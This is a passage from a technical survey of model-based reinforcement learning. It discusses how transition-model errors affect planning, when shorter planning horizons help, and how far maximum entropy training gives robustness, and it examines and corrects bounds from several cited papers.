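for a task that never ends and has no discounting. The forgetting probability m replaces 1 − γ, so a world that forgets with probability 0.1 per step is about as forgiving as a discount factor of 0.9.

In the slip example, suppose that after every payment the agent has a 20% chance of returning to the start and choosing again, regardless of its option or whether it has slipped. If it does not return, the risky option still carries a 5% chance of a slip. What happens after a return is the same for both options, so only the payments before it affect the choice. Those payments total 3.5 on average for the sure option. For the risky option, they total 5 on average under the model and 4.17 under the true dynamics. Over a long horizon, the planner takes the risky option with probability 0.82, compared with 0.66 if it planned with the true dynamics. Without the returns, the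 two probabilities were already 0.998 and 0.24 at 20 steps.

Finally, d itself can overstate an error, particularly when states are continuous. Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, point out that if the dynamics are deterministic, even the smallest shift in the predicted next state gives the maximum distance of 2. If a robot's stride is a millimetre longer than its model assumes, it never lands exactly where the model predicts, so d is 2 and every limit above is useless. But if soft values change by at most L per metre, the extra millimetre changes the average soft value of the next state by at most 0.001L.

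Kara and Yüksel show that, under mild conditions, the policy that is optimal for a wrong model approaches the best achievable cost in the true system as the distance d shrinks to zero. A weaker requirement, which the robot's stride would meet, is that the model's average of every bounded continuous function approaches the true average. They give counterexamples in which this weaker convergence is not enough, so their result then needs further restrictions on the dynamics. Continuity matters because, at a cliff edge for example, a millimetre can separate a high value from a very low one. Models learned from data typically converge only in the weaker sense, so for continuous systems more data does not by itself guarantee a better policy.

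## Planning over a shorter horizon when the model is wrong

The harm from a transition error can grow with the square of the planning horizon, and *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) proves a bound of the same form for ordinary optimal values. A planner could therefore reduce the harm by looking less far ahead than the task lasts, though it would then ignore some real reward. Jiang and colleagues worked out when this helps overall. Below, γ is the discount factor the planner uses, and γ_eval is the one used to measure its performance.

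### What a shorter horizon costs and saves

Suppose a planner computes the best policy for an estimated model with discount factor γ, then follows it under the true dynamics. The planning loss is the policy's shortfall from the best achievable return, both discounted by γ_eval, at the starting state where that shortfall is largest. Let rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and let the planner know the rewards and have n observed outcomes for every action in every state. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

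planning loss ≤ R_max [1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ)] + (2R_max/(1 − γ)²) √(log(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/(2n))

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies the planner could end up choosing. The square brackets contain the total weight of the rewards that a shorter horizon leaves out. With γ_eval = 0.99 and R_max = 1, this is 0 for γ = 0.99, 90 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.

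The rest of the bound comes from estimation error. For a fixed policy, the average over n sampled outcomes differs from the true expected value by at most about R_max/(1 − γ) times the square root in the bound. As in the simulation lemma, these errors add up over the effective horizon, which gives the other factor of 1/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 appears because the errors affect both the chosen policy and the best one.

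If we write c for the square root and ignore its slow change with γ, the bound is lowest at an effective horizon of 1/(4c). Since c shrinks as 1/√n, four times as much data doubles that horizon.

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, evaluated the bound for ten states, two actions and γ_eval = 0.99. The bound is lowest at the full horizon only above about 900,000 samples of each state-action pair, and even then it allows a loss of 50 when the largest possible return is 100. They also report that γ = 0 is best below 50,000 samples, but the formula does not give this result, since its minimum at 50,000 samples is near γ = 0.96.

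This bound assumes that the model's errors come from limited sampling. If the model leaves out slips for some other reason, more data of the same kind will not correct it. Using the simulation lemma in place of the sampling argument gives a version for a fixed transition error d:

planning loss ≤ R_max [1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ)] + R_max γd/(1 − γ)²

The bound is smallest at an effective horizon of (1 + d)/(2d), or at the true horizon if that is shorter. This is 5.5 steps for d = 0.1 and 50.5 for d = 0.01. The inequality also holds for maximum causal entropy policies if the return includes weighted entropy and R_max + α log |A| replaces R_max. The guarantee is weak, since for d = 0.1, γ_eval = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the bound for an ordinary planner is at best 97 out of a possible 100.

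### How many policies the planner can choose from

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of a short horizon as protection against overfitting. A planner compares many policies in the same estimated model, and the more it compares, the more likely one is to look good by chance. They define Π as the set of policies that are optimal under at least one transition model, given the known reward and γ.

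With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so Π contains one policy if each state has a single most rewarding action. Raising γ can add policies but never removes any. For example, if a model is changed so that the agent stays where it is with probability about 0.91 at every step, planning in it with γ = 0.99 ranks policies exactly as planning in the original model with γ = 0.9 does. Any policy that is optimal for some model at 0.9 is therefore also optimal for a slower model at 0.99. If γ is close enough to 1 and at least one state doesn't offer the highest reward, Π contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies. With ten states and two actions, that is 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

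Arumugam and colleagues generated random transition models for ten-state problems and counted the optimal policies they found. The number rose gradually with γ, from 1 at γ = 0 to about 20 at γ = 0.99. A sudden jump at some γ is possible in principle and would make γ hard to use as a control.

The number of policies affects the bound only modestly because it is inside a logarithm and a square root. For ten states and two actions, at 95% confidence, going from one policy to all 1,024 raises the estimation term by about 43%. Raising γ from 0 to 0.99 multiplies the factor 1/(1 − γ)² by 10,000. Most of the penalty on long horizons therefore comes from accumulating errors, and overfitting adds a little. The counting argument also fails for maximum causal entropy policies when γ is above 0. These policies change continuously with the transition model, so there are generally infinitely many of them.

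### How the best horizon grows with data

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, where each action could lead to five of the ten states, and set γ_eval to 0.99. They estimated models from 5, 10, 20 or 50 sequences of ten random actions and planned with different values of γ on each model. In a typical problem, the loss was lowest at an intermediate γ. The average best γ rose with the amount of data but stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. This range gives an effective horizon of less than three steps, compared with 100 steps for γ_eval.

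Fifty sequences give an average of 25 observations per state and action. With so few observations, the bound is lowest at γ = 0. It correctly implies that the best horizon is short and grows with data, but it is too loose to determine how long that horizon should be.

Planning over a short horizon also loses little value in these random problems, because each action scatters the agent over half the states and its effects soon fade. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, studied how such properties limit the loss when the model is accurate. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate one of their bounds, which depends on how much the choice of action can change the next-state probabilities and how much optimal values differ between states. Suppose that switching actions moves at most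 10% of the probability, and that optimal values at γ = 0.9 differ by at most 1. Shortening the horizon from γ = 0.99 to 0.9 then reduces value by at most 8.3, compared with 90 in the general bound. Lefebvre and Durand tighten this further by counting only the states in which the two horizons lead to different actions.

Prior knowledge can substitute for some of the data. *POMRL* (2022) finds that the best planning horizon is longer when there are more samples per task or when an accurate prior for the transition model gets more weight.

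The pattern also appears when the model is exact but the planner can only sample from it. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, a method that plans by simulating many possible futures, on a task in which a robot collects rock samples. An intermediate planning depth always gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

They suggest choosing γ by cross-validation, which computes a policy from one part of the data and evaluates it in a model estimated from the rest. This came close to the best fixed γ at every sample size they tried. However, cross-validation cannot reveal an error that affects all of the data. If someone collected the data on a dry day, a model estimated from any part of it will underestimate the chance of slipping in the rain.

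### Planning for random actions

Arumugam and colleagues tried adding randomness to the policy instead of shortening the horizon. They planned for an agent that takes a random action with probability ε at each step and otherwise takes the best one. The planner accounts for later random actions, so it avoids plans that work only if every step goes as intended. On the same kind of random problems, an intermediate ε worked best, and the best value fell as the model improved. The curves were almost a mirror image of those for the discount factor.

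Their bound suggests why, since it treats a random action as if the agent earned nothing from then on, which has the same effect as discounting by γ(1 − ε). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, that discount is 0.891, and the limit on the reward lost to randomness is 91.7, close to the 90 lost by planning with γ = 0.9 instead. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that random actions shorten the effective horizon because they make later states harder to predict, which reduces those states' influence on the plan. They leave open whether adjusting ε and γ together works better than adjusting either alone.

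A third experiment limited the policy's size. The researchers trained a model of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, on 40,000 episodes, then optimised neural-network policies with between 1 and 2,000 hidden units inside that model. Larger policies kept doing better in the model, but beyond about 250 units they did worse in the actual simulator. This is direct evidence that a planner can exploit errors in its model, and the planning horizon did not cause the effect.

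### Separating the horizon from the temperature

Shortening the horizon also makes a maximum causal entropy policy more random. In the 20-step slip example, the sure option is worth 14. The risky option is worth 12.83 when we include its 5% chance of a slip, which the model leaves out. The table shows the results when the planner looks H steps ahead but the agent has to keep its choice for all 20 steps.

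| Planning horizon H | Temperature α | Probability of risky option | Expected true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.998 | 12.83 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.82 | 13.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 13.33 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.82 | 13.04 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.57 | 13.33 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.998 | 12.83 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.998 | 12.83 |

At a fixed temperature of 1, shorter plans earn more. In the faulty model, the risky option's advantage over a horizon H is 0.3H, and the policy depends only on 0.3H/α, where α is the temperature. Cutting the horizon from 20 to 5 therefore changes the policy exactly as raising the temperature from 1 to 4 would. The planner still favors the risky option, although the sure option is better, and a shorter horizon only weakens that preference. Choosing by coin toss would earn 13.42, more than any of these plans.

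Scaling the temperature in proportion to the horizon, by using αH/20 in place of α, isolates the effect of the horizon. The improvement then disappears, as the last two rows show. With discounting, the scaling factor is (1 − γ_eval)/(1 − γ), so going from 0.99 to 0.9 means dividing α by 10. This correction is exact only if the differences in value between actions grow in proportion to the horizon. In other problems, one could adjust α until the policies being compared have the same average entropy per step. If an experiment shortens the horizon of an entropy-regularised planner at a fixed temperature, its results can't show whether the shorter horizon or the more random policy helped.

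A shorter horizon can help by itself when the model is wrong about distant rewards. Suppose the risky option gives no reward for the first five steps and 1 per step after that, with the same chance of slipping after every step. Its value over 20 steps is 15 under the faulty model, but its true value is 8.31. With H = 20 and α = 1, the planner takes it with probability 0.73 and gets an average return of 9.84. With H = 5, the planner doesn't count the delayed rewards, so the probability drops to 0.03 and the average return rises to 13.83. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 to match the shorter horizon brings the return to almost exactly 14, so the gain does not come from added randomness.

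### When the reward comes late

In the same example, planning over a short horizon earns less reward if there are no slips after all. The delayed option then really is worth 15, and the 20-step planner earns 14.73 at α = 1, while the five-step planner with its matched temperature earns 14.

The loss can be much larger. If the delayed option gives a reward of 10 per step instead of 1, it is worth 150 without slips and 83 with them. But its first five steps give no reward, so the five-step planner takes the sure option, which is worth 14. Here a short horizon does far more harm than a model that ignores the slips, because ignoring them does not change which option is better. The best horizon therefore depends on both the transition error and whether the important rewards come early enough for a short plan to include them.

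Tessler and Mannor address this by changing the reward so that a planner with a short horizon still maximises the original total. A more common solution is to plan a few steps and then add an estimate of the value of the state the plan reaches. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this for a planner that also has a backup controller to prevent accidents. In one navigation task, planning five steps ahead gave clearly more reward and fewer interventions by the backup controller than planning one step ahead. Planning nine steps ahead eventually reached the same performance as planning five.

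Ending a plan with an estimated value replaces model error with a different kind of error. Li, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Guaranteed Policy Improvement Distilled from Model-Based Planning*, analyse maximum entropy planning that ends with the value of the agent's previous policy. If the model is exact, the new policy falls short of the optimum by at most γ^H r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest reward per step with entropy included. For γ = 0.99 and H = 12, this bound is 89% of the largest possible return, so the guarantee is weak for short plans when the previous policy may be poor.

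Planning over a shorter horizon is more promising when the effects of the agent's actions on the environment fade quickly. For regularised planning without discounting, *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) proves that the error from ending a plan at depth H shrinks geometrically as H grows. The proof assumes a correct model, so it bounds the error from planning over a short horizon but doesn't measure the benefit of avoiding model error.

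### Using several horizons

A model may also be accurate in some states and poor in others, so a single horizon may not suit all of them. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that learns how quickly errors accumulate around each state and sets the planning horizon accordingly. The method learned more efficiently than the model-based and model-free baselines.

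Li and colleagues train several models and stop a plan where their predictions differ too much. In a simulated hopping task, the average horizon grew from 2 to 12 steps as the models improved. The researchers also subtract a penalty for disagreement from the reward. A moderate penalty improved performance, while a large one kept the agent from exploring enough. Disagreement can reveal a lack of data, but if no model's training data includes a slip, all the models may predict that the stone is safe.

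*Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Kubo, Parmas and Ishii, 2025) presents a method that also rewards entropy and uses two horizons. It first simulates 20 steps from states the agent has visited to find which states the current policy would reach. From these simulated states, it looks five steps ahead, adds an estimate of the final state's value, and uses the result to improve the policy.

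On ten simulated control tasks, the combination did better than either part alone. On five of these tasks, it needed about the same amount of real experience as MACURA, an earlier method that adapts the length of its simulations, or less. It took 3.3 to 5.2 hours per task, compared with 33 to 104 hours for MACURA. Kubo and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to MACURA making more policy updates, so the difference doesn't directly measure the benefit of using two horizons.

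They also varied each horizon separately. Twenty steps worked better than none for the simulation that generates states, and five steps was a good compromise for the one that improves the policy. The main problem with longer plans in the second simulation was unstable gradients, which can occur even with an accurate model. Five-step plans are still exposed to more than five steps of model error, because they can end 25 simulated steps away from any real state.

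### The horizon in inverse reinforcement learning

A learner can also use a shorter horizon than the demonstrator's. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) studies this for a learner that knows the true dynamics but has few demonstrations. The shorter horizon is meant to avoid overfitting to those demonstrations, so the results do not show that it protects against transition error.

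Their bound closely resembles the one for planning. Let γ_eval be the demonstrator's discount factor, γ the learner's, and N the number of demonstrated state-action pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from following the learner's policy is supposed to be at most

(2R_max/(1 − γ)²) √(log(|S||Π|/(2δ))/(2N)) + R_max [1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ)]

Here Π contains the policies that are optimal for some permitted reward under the known dynamics. The proof does not establish that the error shrinks with more data. The detailed derivation in the appendix allows each demonstration to shift the estimate by up to R_max/(1 − γ) and gives an error bound that grows as √N, whereas the stated bound has 1/√N. The case for a shorter horizon therefore depends on the experiments.

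Xu and colleagues used four kinds of grid world, each with nine actions and a 10% chance of a random move. Two had a few rewarding goal squares, on grids of 10 × 10 and 15 × 15. In the other two, the reward depended on the colours of objects, through a simple rule in one and a more complicated rule in the other. The researchers inferred a reward with each candidate horizon, computed a policy from it, and counted the states in which that policy's action differed from the demonstrator's.

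They tested a linear programming method, for which the demonstrator's discount factor was 0.99, and a maximum entropy method, for which the true horizon was 20 steps. In all four tasks, and for every amount of data, the best horizon was shorter than the true one. With very few demonstrations, a relatively long horizon worked best because it helped the learner extrapolate to states it had not seen. The best horizon dropped sharply with somewhat more data, then gradually lengthened as the data increased further. Cross-validation on a fifth of the demonstrations chose horizons that performed almost as well as the best ones.

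The maximum entropy results warrant caution for two reasons. First, they come from the 2008 method, which weights whole trajectories and so does not compute the causal policy when moves are random. Second, the researchers generated new demonstrations for each horizon while keeping the total number of steps the same. A hundred steps make up five demonstrations of length 20 or twenty of length 5, each from a random starting state. The shorter horizon therefore came with more varied starting points, which may explain part of its advantage.

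A learner can compensate for a shorter horizon with larger reward weights, so the fitted policy need not become more random. If two options differ by a constant reward per step, a learner that assumes 5 steps instead of 20 will infer a per-step difference four times as large from the same choices. Planning over 20 steps with that reward, at the same temperature, would make the policy much less random than the demonstrator's.

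## How much robustness entropy provides by itself

Someone who doubts a planner's transition model could raise the temperature, hoping that a more random policy will cope better with surprises. Eysenbach and Levine argue that maximum entropy training already gives this kind of protection, and state one theorem about changed rewards and another about changed dynamics. The theorem about rewards holds after a small correction, but the one about dynamics needs a larger correction, and its guarantee excludes some of the changes people most want protection from, such as a new obstacle.

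### An entropy bonus as a worst case over rewards

Suppose an adversary can lower the reward of each action a by an amount Δ(a), which may be negative. For a single choice and any policy π,

Σ π(a) r(a) + α × (entropy of π) = min over Δ of { Σ π(a) [r(a) − Δ(a)] + α log Σ exp(Δ(a)/α) }

The left side is the maximum entropy objective. On the right, the first sum is the agent's reward after the change, and the log-sum-exp acts as a penalty on the adversary for making it. The identity is a case of convex duality, in which minimising over Δ gives a function of π. The minimum occurs at Δ(a) = α log π(a) plus any constant, so the adversary lowers the reward most for the actions that the agent takes most often.

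The constant is free because lowering every reward by c takes c from the agent and adds c to the adversary's cost. We can therefore give the adversary a budget ε in place of a cost:

worst-case expected reward = expected reward + α × (entropy of π) − ε

With n actions, the quantity that ε bounds equals α log n even when the rewards are unchanged, so the set of permitted rewards contains the original one only if ε is at least α log n.

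Eysenbach and Levine illustrate their theorem with a two-armed bandit, a single choice between two arms with rewards of 2 and 1. At α = 1, the maximum entropy policy picks the better arm with probability 0.731. The table uses ε = log 2, the smallest budget that includes the original rewards.

| Policy | Probability of the better arm | Return with the original rewards | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
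| Best deterministic policy | 1 | 2 | 1.31 |
| Maximum entropy policy | 0.731 | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The adversary's best move against the maximum entropy policy is to give both arms a reward of 1.62, which leaves the agent indifferent between them. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) connects this indifference to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

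Eysenbach and Levine state that the worst case equals the maximum entropy objective for some positive ε. By the formula above, the two are equal only at ε = 0, and every permitted reward is then at least as high as the original. In the bandit, both arms would have a reward of 2.31 in the worst case. This explains two odd conclusions in their paper, that the policy is not robust to the reward it was trained on and that a higher temperature shrinks the set. Brekelmans and colleagues reverse both conclusions by penalising divergence from a uniform policy, which differs from an entropy bonus only by a constant. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) writes out both ε and the α log n term.

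With the constant in place, a higher temperature does enlarge the set. The adversary can take at most α log 2 from one arm of the bandit, which is 0.07 at α = 0.1, 0.69 at α = 1 and 6.93 at α = 10. The guaranteed return therefore falls from 1.93 to 1.62 to 1.51.

Increasing the budget at a fixed temperature doesn't change the policy, because it lowers every policy's worst case by the same amount. In the 20-step slip example, a budget of 7.17 covers the model's error in valuing the risky option. The guarantee is then 12.83, almost exactly the policy's actual return, but the planner still takes the risky option with probability 0.998 when the sure option would return 14. The set allows for the same shortfall in both options, although the model is wrong about only one of them.

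Eysenbach and Levine also scored policies on four simulated control tasks under the worst permitted reward, r(s, a) − log π(a | s), and only policies trained with maximum entropy did well. The average of this reward is the expected original reward plus the policy's entropy, which is what the algorithm maximises apart from the temperature. The test is therefore weak evidence of robustness to reward errors that someone might make in practice.

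*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any chosen set of rewards, there is a reward whose maximum entropy policy is the best worst-case policy for that set. That reward is the logarithm of the best worst-case policy, so writing it down requires already having solved the problem. Eysenbach and Levine offer an approximation that searches for a reward whose own uncertainty set contains the chosen set. On ten bandit problems, each with five arms and five possible rewards, it reached 91% of the best achievable worst-case performance, compared with 60% for choosing uniformly at random.

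### The theorem about changed dynamics

An error in the transition model acts like an error in the reward, which suggests extending the result to changes in the dynamics. Let T′ be the dynamics used in training, T the changed dynamics, and H the number of steps. The theorem requires all rewards to be positive and is stated for a temperature of 1.

The policy trains on a pessimistic reward in place of r:

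r̄(s, a) = (1/H) log r(s, a) + entropy of the next state under T′(· | s, a)

A divergence measures the change in dynamics along a trajectory:

D = Σₜ log [ Σ T′(s′ | sₜ, a)/T(s′ | sₜ, a) ], where the inner sum runs over all actions a and next states s′

The uncertainty set contains every T for which D, averaged over the policy's trajectories in training, is at most ε.

Let J be the maximum entropy training objective, the expected total of r̄ plus the policy's causal entropy. Eysenbach and Levine state that for every T in the set, the expected total of the original reward is at least H exp(J). Their main version of this bound adds the policy's entropy to the expected reward, and a corollary leaves it out. They also state, in a lemma for discrete actions, that ε is at least the policy's total entropy over the H steps, so a more random policy should be robust to a larger set of changes.

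The proof first uses Jensen's inequality to show that the logarithm of the expected reward under T is at least log H plus the expectation under T′ of (1/H) log r − log(T′/T), summed over steps. In the second step, log(T′/T) takes the place of Δ in the reward result. Because this term depends on both the action and the next state, the duality yields their joint entropy, which is why r̄ includes the transition entropy.

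The stated bound fails in a very simple case. Take one step, a reward of 1 whatever happens, two equally likely actions and deterministic dynamics. Then J = log 2, so the bound promises 2. The agent earns 1, or 1.69 with entropy included. The error is that the proof turns the constraint into a penalty and drops the constant −ε. Restoring it gives

expected total reward under T ≥ H exp(J − ε)

which is exactly 1 in this case, with ε = log 2. The theorem of Ashlag and colleagues for another kind of entropy keeps the −ε.

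The slip example shows how much the correction matters, though the reward after a slip has to be a tiny positive number instead of zero. Over 20 steps, the pessimistic reward adds up to log 1 = 0 for the risky option and log 0.7 = −0.36 for the sure one, so the policy takes the risky option with probability 0.59. The original bound would then guarantee a return of 34, but no policy can earn more than 20. The corrected bound, with ε just large enough to include the slips, guarantees 9.3, and the policy earns 13.3.

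This is better than the 12.83 from ordinary maximum entropy training at a temperature of 1. But if the model is right and there are no slips, the pessimistic policy earns 17.5 and the ordinary one 19.99. Changing the reward has mostly the same effect as raising the temperature. Dividing by H makes the reward small relative to entropy, and training on the original reward at a temperature of about 17 gives the same policy.

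Eysenbach and Levine suggest a second interpretation, in which anyone who trains with an entropy bonus is implicitly solving a robust problem for a different reward. In the slip example, that reward is exp(20) per step for the risky option and exp(14) for the sure one, a ratio of about 400. Losing a third of the risky option's rewards to a slip hardly matters on that scale, so this robustness gives the planner no reason to avoid the risky option.

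The pessimistic reward r̄ also brings back the preference for noisy outcomes that causal entropy was designed to remove. If the noise is the same everywhere, the transition entropy is constant and one can ignore it. Otherwise, computing r̄ requires knowing the dynamics, as Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge.

### Which dynamics the set contains

The set includes the training dynamics only if the budget is at least the value of D when T = T′. In that case every ratio in D is 1, so the inner sum counts combinations of actions and possible next states. For deterministic dynamics with n actions, this gives D = H log n. No other T gives a smaller value, because T cannot exceed 1 and so no action's ratio can be below 1. The policy's entropy equals H log n only if it chooses actions uniformly in every state it visits. For any other policy, the set is empty if the budget equals the policy's entropy.

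The lemma also gives an exact formula for ε, but it has an extra term that depends on the worst-case dynamics, which themselves depend on ε. The formula therefore does not determine how large the set is. One can choose a large enough ε, but a larger ε weakens the corrected bound. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269 at each of 20 steps, and every reward is 1. The return is always 20, but the corrected bound guarantees only 2.2 for the smallest set that includes the training dynamics. Over 100 steps, the guarantee is about 0.0015% of the true return.

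When the dynamics are random, D is not smallest when the dynamics stay the same as in training. For a stone with a 5% slip probability in training, the ratios add up to 2 if nothing changes and to 1.44 if the slip probability rises to 19%. D is also very asymmetric. If the model has no slips but the real slip probability is 5%, the sum rises only from 1 to 1.05. If the model has a 5% slip probability but the real stone is safe, one ratio is 0.05/0 and D is infinite.

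A new obstacle has the same effect, because it makes impossible some transition that the training dynamics allowed, and no finite ε covers that change. This is true even if the policy rarely moves towards the obstacle, since the sum includes every action in each state the policy visits. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to its own motivating example, in which a puck finds its way around a new barrier.

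Eysenbach and Levine work out one example with continuous states. States and actions lie between −10 and 10, and the next state is a linear function of both plus noise with variance 1. The changed dynamics double the variance and shift the mean by β, and the paper gives the condition for belonging to the set as

β²/2 + log(8√π) + log 20 ≤ ε

Redoing the integral gives log(2√(2π)) ≈ 1.61, not log(8√π) ≈ 2.65. The condition also applies to each step, so the right side should be ε/H. The left side is then 4.61 even without a shift, but the entropy of any policy on this range of actions is at most log 20 ≈ 3.00 per step. A pure shift is even harder to include because, as they note, the penalty would be infinite if the variance stayed the same.

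They also list limitations, including that nobody has related their set to the more usual ones based on Kullback–Leibler divergence. The theorem also requires finite transition entropy, which excludes deterministic dynamics with continuous states, and therefore most physics simulators.

### What the experiments measured

The experiments are better evidence for the original intuition than for the theorem. Eysenbach and Levine trained policies with soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for maximum entropy policies, and then changed the environment. When they altered the masses of simulated robots, soft actor-critic with a large temperature did at least as well as two methods that train against an adversary. Giving the adversarial methods larger networks made little difference overall, although one of them then did best on a hopping robot with large masses.

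In one test on the puck task, the puck was moved in a random direction after 20 steps. Policies trained at every temperature did well without this disturbance, but only the one trained at the highest temperature could handle large displacements. The useful temperature depends on the scale of the rewards. It was set to 0.01 for the obstacle test with the puck and 10 for a task in which a robot presses a button.

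In the hardest test, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the worst place to move the hole. For small shifts, both the standard policy and the maximum entropy policy succeeded almost every time. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum entropy policy succeeded, and beyond that both failed.

Unlike a deterministic policy with added noise, a maximum entropy policy is in effect random where randomness is safe according to its model. In a navigation task, it moved precisely near heavily penalized regions and more randomly later, where mistakes mattered less. It often got around a new L-shaped obstacle. The standard policy could also get past the obstacle when the same amount of noise was added at every step, but only by entering the penalized regions.

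Ashlag and colleagues got a less favourable result when they placed an obstacle on the best path in a similar manipulation task. They found that maximising policy entropy typically spreads randomness along a single dominant route, and that the resulting policy can fail badly when something blocks that route. The objective helps to explain this, since a fork between two routes adds at most α log 2 to the entropy term, however long the routes are, while small variations along one route can add entropy at every step.

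Their alternative is state entropy, which rewards a policy for spreading its time over many states. Of the policies they compared, the one trained this way often got around the obstacle, and it did no worse under smaller, more uniform changes. The advantage shrinks when the algorithm has few simulated runs to evaluate each policy. Adding policy entropy to state entropy weakens their theoretical guarantee against changed dynamics, but it often helped in their experiments, so the guarantee is a poor guide to which combination works best.

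Results are also mixed when the agent's observations are noisy. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested controllers for two chaotic systems. For the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection, robustness kept improving as the temperature rose. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable fronts and flows, robustness improved up to an intermediate temperature and then got worse.

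### Transition errors need a penalty that depends on values

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, started from the uncertainty set and asked which penalty would reproduce its worst case. If only the reward is uncertain, the penalty depends on the policy alone. If the transitions are uncertain, it also depends on the value function. For rewards within a distance ρ of the assumed ones and transition probabilities within a distance τ, both measured by the Euclidean norm, the penalty in state s is

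ρ‖π(· | s)‖ + γτ‖V‖ ‖π(· | s)‖

Here ‖V‖ is the norm of the vector of state values. The first term is smallest when the policy is uniform, so it encourages randomness much as entropy does. The second term multiplies this effect by the size of the values. This fits the one-step bound on model error, which grows with the spread of the soft values. An entropy bonus with a fixed temperature has no such term, so it cannot adjust when a longer horizon makes the values larger.

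The formula is conservative in that the set allows changes after which the probabilities no longer add up to 1. The penalty therefore depends on the size of the values as well as their spread.

Derman and colleagues call decision processes with both penalties twice regularised. Planning with their method on a 5 × 5 grid took 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.01 for ordinary planning and about 119 for a standard robust planner. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), an extended version, presents this as a way to learn with robustness guarantees using less computation. The convergence proof requires τ to be below (1 − γ)/(γ√|S|), where |S| is the number of states. With 100 states, this limit is 0.011 for γ = 0.9 and 0.001 for γ = 0.99, so the method can allow for less error as the horizon grows.

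They also show that protecting against transition errors does not always require a random policy. If the adversary can choose the error for each state and action separately, some deterministic policy is optimal, because each action has its own worst-case value and the agent can take the action with the highest one. In the slip example, a planner that allows for a slip probability of up to 5% on the risky option values that option at 12.83 and always takes the sure option. Randomness can help when the adversary's choices for different actions are linked, for example by a shared budget, because the agent can then spread its risk.

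Ashlag and colleagues prove more generally that no nonzero penalty that depends only on the policy and the assumed dynamics can equal a worst case over transitions. If every reward is zero, the dynamics make no difference to the return, so the penalty would have to be zero too. No kind of entropy can therefore match the worst case exactly, but lower bounds such as the corrected theorem above are still possible. Mai and Jaillet avoid the problem by putting the worst case over transitions directly into the soft recursion.

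### When entropy misleads the policy

Randomness can also reduce reward when the model is exactly right. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, give an example with two moves, each a number between −1 and 1. A negative first move leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad state. From the good state, a second move between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1, and any other move earns −20. From the bad state, every move earns −1.

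The best policy goes to the good state. But at α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the good state has a soft value of about −0.62 and the bad state about −0.30, so the maximum entropy policy goes to the bad state 58% of the time. Only a tenth of the moves work in the good state, so the policy has to be precise there and collects little entropy, while in the bad state it can move freely. The policy prefers the good state only at temperatures below about 0.86, so raising the temperature to gain robustness can make it favor the bad state.

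A small error in the model makes the maximum entropy policy do worse. Suppose the range of successful second moves is actually −0.05 to 0.15. A deterministic policy that aims for 0, the middle of the expected range, still earns 1. The maximum entropy policy spreads its moves evenly over the range it believes is safe, so a quarter of them now fail, and its average reward from the good state is −4.25. The deterministic policy is more robust here because it keeps a margin on both sides.

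Zhang and colleagues prove that adding states to any problem with continuous actions can make the maximum entropy policy in a chosen state take any form, without changing the truly optimal policy. The construction is artificial, but they found a similar pattern in practice. They compared soft actor-critic with proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm that does not maximise entropy, using five random seeds per task. Soft actor-critic did worse at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better on a hopping robot, a two-link arm and a task with a wall in the way.

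The two algorithms differ in more than entropy, so this comparison alone does not identify the cause. To test the effect of entropy more directly, the researchers modified soft actor-critic to ignore the entropy bonus wherever soft values and ordinary values disagreed strongly. The modified version performed better on the vehicle and the quadrotor. Every policy acted in the same environment it trained in, so these results measure how much entropy hurts performance in tasks that demand precision, not how well it protects against changed dynamics.

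A planner may do better to use what it knows about which actions are good. In *Bayesian regularization of empirical MDPs*, Gupta, Hill and colleagues (2022) estimated transition probabilities from 100 samples per state in a ten-state problem where the same action was always best. Sampling noise made the unregularised planner choose the wrong action in some states. They replaced the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a prior policy that favoured the better action, and the return under the true dynamics rose as the prior became stronger. This penalty is equivalent to the usual entropy bonus with the logarithm of the prior added to the reward. A uniform prior would add the same amount for every action and so would not affect the policy, which means the improvement came from the information about which action was better.

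## Learning from a demonstrator whose environment differs

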